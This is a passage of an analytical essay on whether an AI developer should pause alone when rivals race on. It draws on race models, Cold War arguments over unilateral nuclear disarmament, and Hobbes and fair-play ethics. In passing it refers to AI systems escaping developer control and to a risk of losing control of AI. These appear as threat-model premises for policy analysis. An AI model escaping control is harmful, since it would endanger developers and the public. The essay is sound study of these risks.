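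How careful A should be depends on how much extra care changes its chances of being first and of causing a disaster. In the table, taking even more care raises the total risk very slightly, but it would have lowered the risk if A had kept a 31% chance of being first instead of 30%. Taking slightly less care could also lower the total risk, for example to 10.5% if it gave A a 50% chance of being first and a 6% chance of disaster.

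Let *p* be A's chance of being first, *a* the chance of disaster if A is first, and *b* the chance of disaster if a rival is. The total risk is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which equals *b* − *p*(*b* − *a*). Taking part therefore lowers the risk by *p*(*b* − *a*), which in this case is 0.4 × 0.10, or four percentage points. This reduction is large if A is both likely to win and much safer than its rivals, and zero if A is certain to lose or is no safer than they are.

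Pausing is better if it lowers the rivals' risk by more than those four points, from 15% to below 11%. That could happen if B and C had been hurrying mainly to beat A, or if the pause persuaded them or a government to act. If A instead takes the slower, more careful course, a smaller drop is enough, because the total falls below 11% once the rivals' risk drops to about 14.8%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that only the first system matters. Suppose instead that each system brings an independent risk of disaster, 5% from A's and 15% from B's and C's combined. If all three developers go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19%. If A pauses, the risk falls to 15%, even if B and C do not react.

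### What the formal models predict

Economists and other researchers have built models in which developers react according to their incentives. The models depend on simplified assumptions and cannot forecast what real companies will do, but they help explain when a pause by one developer would make the world safer.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Each team has a random level of capability, between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from zero, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to one, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for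 itself, given what the others choose.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero once *μ* is at least *en*. When *μ* and *e* are both one, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. In the two-team case, halving the enmity *e* removes the risk. Letting the two teams know each other's capabilities instead raises it from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. A leader with a big enough lead can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

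On these figures, the risk falls from 67% to 50% if one of three teams never enters the race, which is the opposite of what critics of lone pauses fear. The teams in this version are equally careful, so the two that remain are no less careful than the one that is missing, and they face less competition. In the worked example, A is the most careful developer, and its rivals do not react when it leaves. A real pause might both remove a careful developer and reduce competition, and the models cannot establish which effect would be larger.

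Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms compete, they shift resources towards speed and the risk grows. But the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, possibly leaving all of them better off. Rivals have little reason to slow down if they expect the company to speed up again, so a promise that lapses as soon as they come close may influence them less than an unconditional one.

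*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates what one developer's restraint would achieve. Gan's model covers the period in which AI advances from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. In it, three developers each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and treats it as the upper end of a range.

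If one developer cuts this research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%. In this model, one developer holding back alone therefore makes the world safer, but it reduces the risk by only 27% as much as the common rule would.

Rivals do not always slow down in Gan's model. With three developers, they slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize for winning is more than three times what each developer would be worth without the prize. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. But most of the benefit of lone restraint does not depend on their response. Gan assumes that each developer's work adds its own share of the danger, as in the second version of the worked example, so by his formula the risk would still fall to about 61% if the rivals changed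 nothing.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who copy whichever strategies are most successful. Unsafe development is cheaper and faster, but a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's gains. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group and becomes the norm. Above 78%, safe development becomes the norm without intervention. Between the two, the group would do better by developing safely, but unsafe development tends to spread.

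Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers make binding promises to be safe, with penalties for breaking them. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers promise to be safe if the other does too, punish cheats, and act unsafely if the other refuses to promise. At higher risks, the most successful developers act safely without any agreement. This suggests that restraint should depend on the other developer's promise when the danger is moderate, but not when it is great. But the model leaves out harm to outsiders, who might want unconditional restraint at much lower risks.

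### Would careless developers set the pace?

Anthropic's claim that the least careful developers would set the pace conflates speed with safety. If B and C are already going as fast as they can, A's pause cannot make them faster. If A is in front, its pause slows progress at the frontier until a rival catches up. But if A is also more careful than its rivals, pausing alone may mean that a less safe developer finishes first.

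The extra time may outweigh the harm of A's absence if people use it well. Suppose A's pause delays the first system by four months, and in each of those months safety research and new regulation lower B and C's risk by one percentage point. Their risk then falls from 15% to 11%, which exactly cancels that harm. With a longer delay or faster progress on safety, the pause would make the world safer.

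How long a leader can pause depends on how quickly its rivals advance without it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. This may be because a follower progresses faster when it has someone to learn from. In a two-country model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from the spread of the leader's advances.

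In that model, a leading country that pauses alone and works on safety has up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The chance of a global catastrophe is 29% if it pauses at the best time, compared with 80% if both countries race and about 7% if both pause for two years. A single company would have less time, because other companies in its own country are often only a few months behind.

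Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* offers a reason why even a self-interested leader might pause. In their model, only the most advanced system creates danger, so a follower adds none until it overtakes the leader. In some equilibria, the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety measures, then stops until either those measures or its rival catches up. Its existing system remains dangerous during the pause.

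A leader can also make its rivals more reckless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field. Suppose B and C pose a 15% risk when A competes but would pose only a 10% risk if it didn't. The total risk is then 11% with A in the race and 10% without it, so A makes the world less safe by taking part. A would miss this if it assumed its rivals would be just as careless without it. The size of the effect in the real industry is uncertain, because the models use assumptions about how rivals respond, not measurements.

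### Can a firm judge its own case?

To decide whether to pause on these grounds, A has to estimate its own risk, its rivals' risk, its chance of being first and how the others would react. It can study its own systems but must guess at much of the rest.

A company's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because a company that wants to continue has an incentive to believe that its own systems are safe and that its rivals are reckless and will not change. If A's true risk is 12% instead of 5%, taking part lowers the total risk by only 1.2 points, and a pause would be better if it lowered the rivals' figure by slightly more than that. B and C can reason the same way. If each of the three carries on because it thinks it is the safest, at least two are wrong. Outside evaluators could check a company's view of its own safety, but they would find it harder to predict how its rivals would respond to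 a pause.

A would not be impartial even if its estimates were accurate, because it would keep the profits of going faster while others bore much of the danger. In Gan's model, a racing developer will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the danger at least 33 times as much as the three developers would require if they decided together. Even when deciding together, the developers count only their own losses.

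The argument also sets no limit on how much danger is acceptable. If A cannot influence its rivals, all that matters is whether it is safer than they are. Suppose A's system had a 50% chance of causing a disaster and theirs had a 60% chance. If A had a 40% chance of being first, taking part would lower the total risk of disaster from 60% to 56%, so by this argument A should still carry on.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race once there are enough competitors, even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) describes a similar trap for the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit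 risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

The argument can still support stopping in some circumstances. Continuing would not improve safety if A were no safer than its rivals or had no real chance of being first, and A should pause if that would change their behaviour enough. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely fits this reasoning, because a careful developer getting there first does not help if every developer would cause a disaster. A company that relies on the argument could make it easier to test by stating in advance what evidence would lead it to stop.

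Adding up the risks also doesn't settle whether A is morally permitted to go ahead. In the worked example, A accepts a 2% chance of causing a disaster itself (0.4 × 0.05) to lower the total risk by four percentage points. Someone who thinks A has a special duty not to cause disasters could accept all of these numbers and still think it would be wrong for A to go ahead.

### Pausing as a signal

Much of the case for a lone pause depends on whether others would follow. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and model two firms in a similar position. In their model, when the danger is high enough relative to the profits from continuing, each firm wants to stop if and only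 if the other does.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are both rational, one can stop in the confidence that its rival will follow, so neither races past a certain point. But if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. They are certain to do so if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster detection does not always help, because with a moderate level of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

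The AI Futures Project thinks a pause could help create the missing trust. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He expects making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks the country probably needs an agreement with China. Under his proposal, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, go as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

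A pause could be more convincing than a declaration because it uses up part of a valuable lead, and a government that was only pretending would be reluctant to do that. Some evidence also supports acting early. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the best time for a leader to pause alone is at the very start if the dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed, but almost 15 months in if it would last 36 months.

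The main reply is Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. If China's leaders wanted to win no matter what the United States did, they would use the pause to catch up. Lifland's plan limits this loss by allowing the United States to resume development, but the US government would have to realise that the talks had failed while it still had a lead. That could be difficult if China could hide its progress. China might also doubt the signal if it expected the Americans to resume soon.

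Lifland's case also concerns a whole country. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google carried on, China would learn little about American intentions. A company's pause might have more influence on its direct competitors and its own government. If nobody followed, the company could resume, as Irving proposes, which would limit what it lost by trying.

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is a modest example. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the delay makes the world much safer, it will probably be because others respond to it. During the Cold War, campaigners for unilateral nuclear disarmament also hoped that a rival would respond to one side's restraint.

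## What did the argument over unilateral nuclear disarmament show?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on nuclear deterrence, threatening to retaliate if the other attacked. Supporters of unilateral disarmament wanted their own country to give up its nuclear weapons even if the rival kept its own. In the 1980s, philosophers argued in detail about whether it could be right to disarm without any assurance that the rival would do the same.

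### Lackey's calculation

The philosopher Douglas Lackey recalls in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (1986) that 700,000 people demonstrated for peace in New York's Central Park in June 1982. That summer he published "Missiles and Morals", in which he argued that deterrence as practised could not be justified by its consequences. He summarises the argument in *Immoral Risks* (1985).

Lackey compared the most likely kind of nuclear war under each policy. In a war under deterrence, both superpowers would fire, whereas only the Soviet Union could if the United States had disarmed. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as the one-sided attack. If lives matter most, deterrence is better only if it makes war less than one-fifteenth as likely. For example, if a disarmed United States had a 30% chance of suffering a nuclear attack, deterrence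 would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 2%. Lackey did not believe deterrence was that effective, and concluded that the United States would do better to disarm alone.

This calculation weights each disaster by its probability, as the one for A's safety case does. It does not require the Soviet Union to disarm in return or have good intentions, but someone must be able to estimate the probabilities, and people are bad at estimating the chance of rare disasters. Copp's *Introduction* to a set of papers on deterrence and disarmament gives two examples from 1986. Two months before the Chernobyl accident, a magazine quoted Ukraine's power minister as saying that a Soviet reactor would melt down once in 10,000 years. Estimates of the chance of a fatal space shuttle accident ranged from one in 100 flights to NASA's one in 100,000. When expert estimates can differ by a factor of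 a thousand, a calculation whose result depends on a factor of fifteen is unreliable.

### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

Two philosophers replied to Lackey in the summer of 1983. One was Gregory Kavka, who wrote "Doubts about Unilateral Disarmament" and had already proposed a different way to make the choice.

Kavka thought a superpower had to choose between a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, and a greater risk of a lesser one, domination by its rival. He proposed choosing by the disaster avoidance principle, which McMahan (1986) quotes in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. The principle applies when someone can rank the possible disasters by how bad and how likely they are, but has no reliable figures for either. Kavka held that it is then rational to choose whatever "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". He preferred this to simply avoiding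 the worst possible outcome, and he did not think anyone could plausibly make the choice by calculating expected value. He thought the principle favoured deterrence.

Some invented probabilities show how the two methods can disagree:

| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Unilateral disarmament | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |

Kavka's principle favors deterrence, because its 3% risk is lower than disarmament's 5.5%. But if domination counts as one unit of harm and war as ten, deterrence scores 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 and disarmament 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10, so someone minimizing expected harm would choose disarmament. The two sides could therefore agree on every number in the table and still reach opposite conclusions.

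Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who favoured disarmament, questioned whether Kavka could use his own principle here. Kavka assumed that war was less likely under deterrence than domination would be under disarmament (2% against 5% in the table). But each policy carries both risks, so he also needed to compare war under disarmament with domination under deterrence. If war under disarmament is the less likely of these two, as it is in the table, knowing the order of the probabilities is not enough to apply the principle. If the risks of deterrence rose from 2% and 1% to 4% and 3%, all four probabilities would stay in the same order, but deterrence would now carry a 7% chance of disaster, against 5.5% for disarmament, and Kavka's principle would favour disarming. Someone who knew only the order could not tell which policy the principle favoured.

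McMahan's own principle was that one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad outcome more likely. This holds only if the increase in probability is not significantly larger than the decrease, and if other bad effects do not outweigh the gain. He argued that nuclear war was much worse than Soviet domination, above all because it might prevent future generations from existing. People under Soviet rule could at least hope that it would end.

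The rest of his case was about facts. He thought deterrence was likely to lead to war because it drove both sides to build weapons suited to a first strike, kept each afraid of the other, and left them exposed to false alarms. If the United States disarmed, it could not start a nuclear war by mistake, and most Soviet missiles would no longer have targets. McMahan conceded that the Soviet Union might then use nuclear threats to force a surrender. But the United States could rearm, other frightened countries might build their own weapons, and the Soviet Union would struggle to govern a large, hostile population.

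He argued only that unilateral disarmament was better than deterrence as it then existed. He left open whether a third policy, such as keeping the smallest arsenal that would deter a nuclear attack, was better than both. In a 1981 book, *British Nuclear Weapons: For and Against*, he had also considered the easier case of Britain. Because its American ally had a far larger arsenal, Britain stood to lose less protection by disarming than the United States did, but its weapons also made up only a small part of the danger.

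### Hardin's reply and Lackey's answer

The other reply to Lackey, by the political theorist Russell Hardin, was titled "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament". Even if disarming alone is better than carrying on as before, it may be worse than keeping weapons while negotiating mutual disarmament, because a country that has already given up its arsenal has nothing left to trade. Kavka (1987) took a similar position in a book on nuclear deterrence, criticising unilateral disarmament and supporting mutual disarmament.

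Hardin (1986), in *Deterrence and Moral Theory*, argued that nuclear weapons make outcomes matter more than the nature of anyone's actions, because they might bring about the worst outcome imaginable. His dispute with Lackey was therefore mostly about which policies were available and what they would lead to. According to Copp, Hardin also argued that a country interested only in defence might keep developing weapons for fear that its rival would overtake it. Two such countries could arm against each other although neither wanted to attack, much as developers in an assurance game might all race because each expects the others to.

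Lackey answered both critics in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983) and held to his argument. His later review of a book by the philosopher Anthony Kenny shows how much of the disagreement was factual. Nearly everyone wanted to prevent nuclear war, so Lackey thought the debate should compare how likely different policies were to prevent it. Defenders of deterrence believed the Soviet Union was almost certain to attack a disarmed West. Kenny had replied that nobody knew the probabilities, but Lackey preferred to argue at length that the defenders' estimates were false.

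Lackey's second argument was about who bore the risk. By his count, the five countries that practised deterrence had 33% of the world's population, but a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people elsewhere. He drew on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who had argued that it is fair to impose a risk on people only if they impose a similar risk in return, as drivers do on one another. People in countries without nuclear weapons could not impose a similar risk on the nuclear powers, and Lackey pointed out that those powers were working hard to make sure they never could.

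The risks that A, B and C impose on one another by skipping their safety cases might pass Fletcher's test, but the risks they impose on the public fail it, because the public does not endanger them in return.

Lackey added that the United States could not claim credit for not starting a preventive war, just as a driver does not contribute to public safety by staying sober. On that view, a developer does not earn the right to skip one precaution by taking another that it was already obliged to take.

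### Threatening innocent people

Other opponents of deterrence thought the probabilities were irrelevant. *The Ethics of the Bomb* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 1990) gives a simple version of their argument. Deterrence requires an intention to retaliate after a large nuclear attack. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people, and it is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do, so deterrence is wrong.

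Someone who wants to keep the weapons has to reject one of these steps, and each is awkward to reject:

- Perhaps a government can bluff, and threaten retaliation without intending it. But a bluff is hard to keep up in an open society.
- Perhaps retaliation would be permissible. But it would kill millions of innocent people when there might be little left to defend.
- Perhaps it can be right to intend something wrong. But an intention to murder seems wrong even if nobody carries it out.

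Kavka took the third way out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he assumed that any reasonable ethics must give substantial weight to consequences. If intending to retaliate prevents a catastrophe, the good this does may outweigh the wrong of having the intention. Lackey's review of Kenny offers an example. Suppose a country could reduce its chance of suffering a nuclear attack from 90% to 10%, but only by building a machine that was sure to retaliate. The country would never strike first, and the machine would not greatly increase the number of deaths if war came. Many people would think it permissible to build the machine and turn it on, even though the retaliation itself would be wrong.

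Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, put less weight on intention and more on willingness. Everyone in the military chain of command had to be prepared to massacre civilians if ordered to, and he thought this was already immoral, however unlikely the order was. He appealed to the maxim that two wrongs do not make a right. He wanted the West to scrap many of its weapons, including much of the British and French arsenals, but not to give up everything at once. It would keep some nuclear submarines under a policy of never using them.

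John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez went further in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They held that no one may intend to kill innocent people, even conditionally, and that the Western powers therefore had to renounce their deterrent at once, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. They accepted that this might well lead to Soviet domination. They also denied that anyone could settle the question by adding up consequences, because they thought goods such as life and political freedom could not be measured on a common scale.

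Lackey saw that the two camps were divided over whether the moral ideal is to have as few murders in the world as possible or for each person to choose not to be a murderer. A rival's behaviour matters a great deal under the first ideal, because it changes what one's own restraint will achieve, but much less, and perhaps not at all, under the second. People could also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. McMahan wanted the United States to disarm, but in *Deterrence and Deontology* he rejected the argument from wrongful intentions.

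That argument does not transfer easily to AI, because a developer that skips its safety case does not intend to hurt anyone and does not need to threaten to. But Kenny also pointed out that in civil life a killer can be guilty of murder without meaning to kill, if he shows a reckless disregard for human life, and he held that the same was true in war. If A trains a system that it has good reason to think might kill thousands of people, it could be open to the charge of recklessness, and it could not answer by pointing out that B and C were reckless too.

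### How rivals responded to unilateral steps

No superpower tried the complete disarmament that the philosophers argued about, but governments took many smaller steps on their own. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, Horowitz defines unilateral disarmament as the total and rapid dismantling of a military establishment. He defines an initiative as a limited step that a government announces in advance and takes without demanding anything in return.

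The psychologist Charles Osgood turned such initiatives into a strategy in 1962. He suggested that one side should make a small concession, announce it publicly and invite the other to respond. If the other side reciprocated, the next concession could be larger. If it took advantage, the first side should resist and then try again. The first side would keep enough weapons to defend itself throughout, so its survival would never depend on the other's goodwill.

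Nuclear testing shows how such steps can fail. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing, just after finishing a large series of tests. The United States and Britain went ahead with theirs, and the Soviet Union started again that autumn. In November all three stopped while they negotiated a treaty, with no formal agreement or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first, and in 1960 France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of tests that it had evidently been preparing during the talks. The series included the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, and the following year President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

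He did offer something close to it in June 1963, when he said in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. This was a competitor-contingent commitment about tests that other countries could detect from far away. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. Supporters of Osgood's strategy often cite this as a success, and the timing fits. But Kennedy's promise was probably not the only cause, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments a few months earlier, and they had been discussing a test ban for years.

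In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons regardless of what other countries did. His advisers thought the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear ones, so the sacrifice was small. His decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme and later moved to the United States, said he had long believed the Americans were secretly continuing theirs too. Nixon's decision could not reassure people who had no way to check that the American programme had really ended.

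Still, restraint can be right even if a rival takes advantage of it, and the Soviet programme does not show that Nixon was wrong. The United States kept its ability to deter an attack by other means, and an American programme would have carried its own risk of leaks.

The most successful unilateral cuts came at the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons stationed overseas, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for a treaty. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures, and the two countries withdrew thousands of warheads. Gorbachev had his own reasons to act, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and both governments feared losing control of the weapons. The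 two countries set up no formal verification, and American officials later questioned whether Russia had done everything it promised.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. A Russian test five months earlier had scattered more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, which could hit anyone's spacecraft, including Russia's. More than thirty countries have since made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported the pledge by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China among those against. Most of the countries that joined the United States had never carried out such a test, and its main rivals, Russia and China, did not join.

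Words alone have tended to persuade rivals least. The Soviet Union repeatedly renounced the first use of nuclear weapons, but an essay in The New York Review of Books described the usual Western reaction as "cynical disbelief and derision". The writer thought people had dismissed the pledge too quickly. Time's *The Dilemma of Nuclear Doctrine* shows this attitude by treating Soviet statements of doctrine as an aid to propaganda. Such disbelief can become a reason not to hold back. For example, the philosopher James Sterba considers the claim that one superpower may threaten retaliation because the other's professed policy of pure defence is not believable.

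The opposite worry is that a rival will believe the restraint and exploit it. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* warns that steps the other side doesn't match could embolden aggressors. The Soviet test series of 1961 gives this some support, though it broke a truce that both sides had observed for almost three years. Nothing in the record suggests that a limited unilateral step led to an attack.

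### Testing "on an equal basis"

Governments also use rivals' behaviour to justify abandoning restraint. On 30 October 2025, President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. The United States had not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992.

This is an argument for matching, so it depends on an accurate account of what the rivals have done. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. These were tests of delivery systems, which the United States also conducts, and neither involved a nuclear explosion. If Trump meant tests like these, the two countries were already equal. A few days later, he said in a television interview that Russia and China were secretly testing nuclear weapons underground. If that were true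 and matching were justified, it would be a reason for explosive tests.

On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Three days later, President Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations to test nuclear weapons. An ambiguous promise to match a rival's testing had prompted that rival to consider testing. A developer that lowers its precautions because it suspects that B has secretly lowered its own could likewise prompt B to consider lowering them, when B might not have done so before.

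### From arsenals to AI systems

Deterrence is the most important difference between the two cases. If deterrence works, a nuclear arsenal protects its owner because it is dangerous to others, and a country that disarms gives up that protection. An AI system that might escape its developer's control endangers the developer along with everyone else, and that danger deters nobody. A therefore gains something from making a safety case even if B and C never make one.

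It is also a much smaller step than disarmament, since A keeps building. The closest nuclear parallel may be the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to its warheads in the early 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. It had good reason to install them whatever the Soviet Union did.

On another point, the nuclear case favours unilateral restraint more than the AI case does. Lackey's argument was strong because a two-sided war needs two armed sides, so one country could rule out the worst outcome by disarming. A cannot do the same if B's or C's system could cause a catastrophe alone. McMahan could say that most Soviet missiles would have no targets left once the American ones had gone, but nothing equivalent applies to an AI system that its developer has failed to control.

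Arguments about China involve almost the same choice that Kavka described. Racing may make it more likely that AI goes catastrophically wrong but less likely that authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Someone who applies the disaster avoidance principle will look for the policy most likely to prevent both outcomes, while someone who thinks as McMahan did will give far more weight to whichever is worse. Better forecasts would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because the two sides also weigh the outcomes differently.

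McMahan also objected that the arguments for deterrence "do not refer to unique features of any particular country's situation", so they entitle every country to an arsenal. A developer's claim that it must not fall behind reckless rivals is equally general, so it entitles every developer to keep up.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply ideas from international relations to AI. They use "restraint" to mean not threatening other countries' survival, and ask how the United States could convince other countries of its restraint if it had AI powerful enough to dominate them. Otherwise a frightened rival might attack first, or develop AI recklessly to keep up. As a precedent, they cite times during the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, although it could have aimed for the ability to win a war.

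They find two reasons such promises are harder to believe in the case of AI. First, power may shift. A country might keep its word while it is weak, then break it once AI has made it so strong that the penalties seem trivial. Second, intentions may change, because leaders are replaced or are tempted by what they can now do. Both could affect a company's promise to hold back. The penalty for breaking it may look small beside the value of winning, and the people who made the promise may no longer be in charge. A rival that sees A pause today learns little about what A will do when it is about to finish first.

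Patell and Guest do not think this makes restraint hopeless. A rival that is unsure whether domination is possible, or whether the United States wants it, may need only some reassurance to decide against war. They add that a reputation for restraint makes later promises easier to believe, which supports Osgood's advice to begin with small steps. Amodei's offer to admit outside evaluators, which Altman said OpenAI would match, followed a similar pattern.

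Verification is harder for AI than for most nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, and distant instruments can detect a large explosion, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its owner is testing a model for safety or training a more dangerous one. AI is closer in this respect to biology, where the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons and where the Soviet Union deceived its treaty partners for years. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step towards making any promise about the pace of development verifiable. But companies can admit inspectors more easily than hostile states can, and he lists checking compliance as one of the challenges of any agreement with authoritarian governments.

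Companies also differ from states in what they have to protect. Kenny rejected pacifism partly because a pacifist government might fail to protect its citizens' liberties, but a company has no citizens. If it falls behind, it may lose customers and investors, and perhaps go out of business, but it does not face conquest. To use the national defence argument, a company has to show that the country's safety depends on its success, which is hard when its closest rivals are in the same country.

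Foreign governments may not distinguish so sharply between a company and the state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. If that is typical, a sudden advance by one American company could alarm Beijing as much as a government project would, even though one company's pause would do little to reassure it.

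The superpowers also had no government above them that could make both disarm, whereas the US government could require the American AI companies A, B and C to complete their safety cases before any of them starts training. A company can hold back alone as a temporary measure while it presses for such a law.

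## Does a duty to hold back lapse when rivals take advantage of it?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes used rival kings as his example of people with no government above them. Even in peacetime, they kept their weapons pointed at one another. Hobbes called this a state of war, and his account of what morality could demand of people in it is an early version of the argument that A need not hold back if B and C will not.

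### When it is unsafe to comply

Hobbes thought that reason teaches everyone certain rules for living in peace, such as keeping agreements and claiming no right that one would deny to others. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he writes that these laws of nature always bind *in foro interno* (in conscience), so everyone must want them to take effect, but do not always bind *in foro externo* (in conduct). Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin". Hobbes thought the laws could not require this, because they exist to keep people alive.

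Hobbes limits this permission. The wish for peace has to be an "unfeigned and constant endeavour", so A would have to keep seeking an agreement with B and C, and hold back as soon as it had enough assurance that they would too. If they reach an agreement that no government can enforce, a reasonable suspicion that the other side will cheat makes it void, but only if the suspicion rests on something that happened after the agreement was made. If A already thought B unreliable when it agreed, it cannot later leave for that reason. And if B has already done its part, A must do its own, even if it would gain by cheating. Hobbes imagines a fool who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever doing so benefits him, and replies that others would accept such a person as an ally only by mistake.

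A company is also in less danger than the people Hobbes had in mind. If A loses four months and some customers, the courts and the police still protect it, and B cannot lawfully seize its computers. Hobbes's argument suits hostile states better than companies in one country. The argument is weaker still if A's own system might kill the people who build it, since Hobbes's laws of nature forbid people from doing what would destroy them.

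Hobbes saw that everyone in a state of war judges for themselves whether their fears are justified. He also thought that nobody is a fit judge in their own case, and that people who want peace should take their disputes to an arbitrator. A developer that followed this advice would let someone else, such as an outside evaluator, decide whether its rivals had defected.

### The principle of fair play

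Another argument for releasing A relies on fairness, not survival. H. L. A. Hart proposed its central idea in 1955, and Rawls developed it (both quoted in Simmons 1979, *The Principle of Fair Play*). Hart wrote that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from their restraint. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, gives the example of a railway with ticket machines but no barriers. A passenger who rides without paying wrongs the passengers who bought tickets, even if the train would have run anyway.

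Tosi finds five conditions in Hart's and Rawls's versions of the principle:

- The scheme has rules that give each person a part to play.
- It is reasonably just, and shares its benefits and burdens fairly.
- The person has voluntarily accepted what it provides.
- What it provides is a real benefit, worth the cost of following the rules.
- Cooperating costs the participants something.

In a 1964 essay, Rawls added that the scheme's benefits must depend on everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperating. This helps explain why defection might release A from its duty. While B and C complete their safety cases, their sacrifice gives A a safer world and an even race, and A would cheat them by skipping its own safety case. Once they stop, A has no sacrifice to reciprocate. If A continues, B and C benefit from its restraint without doing their part.

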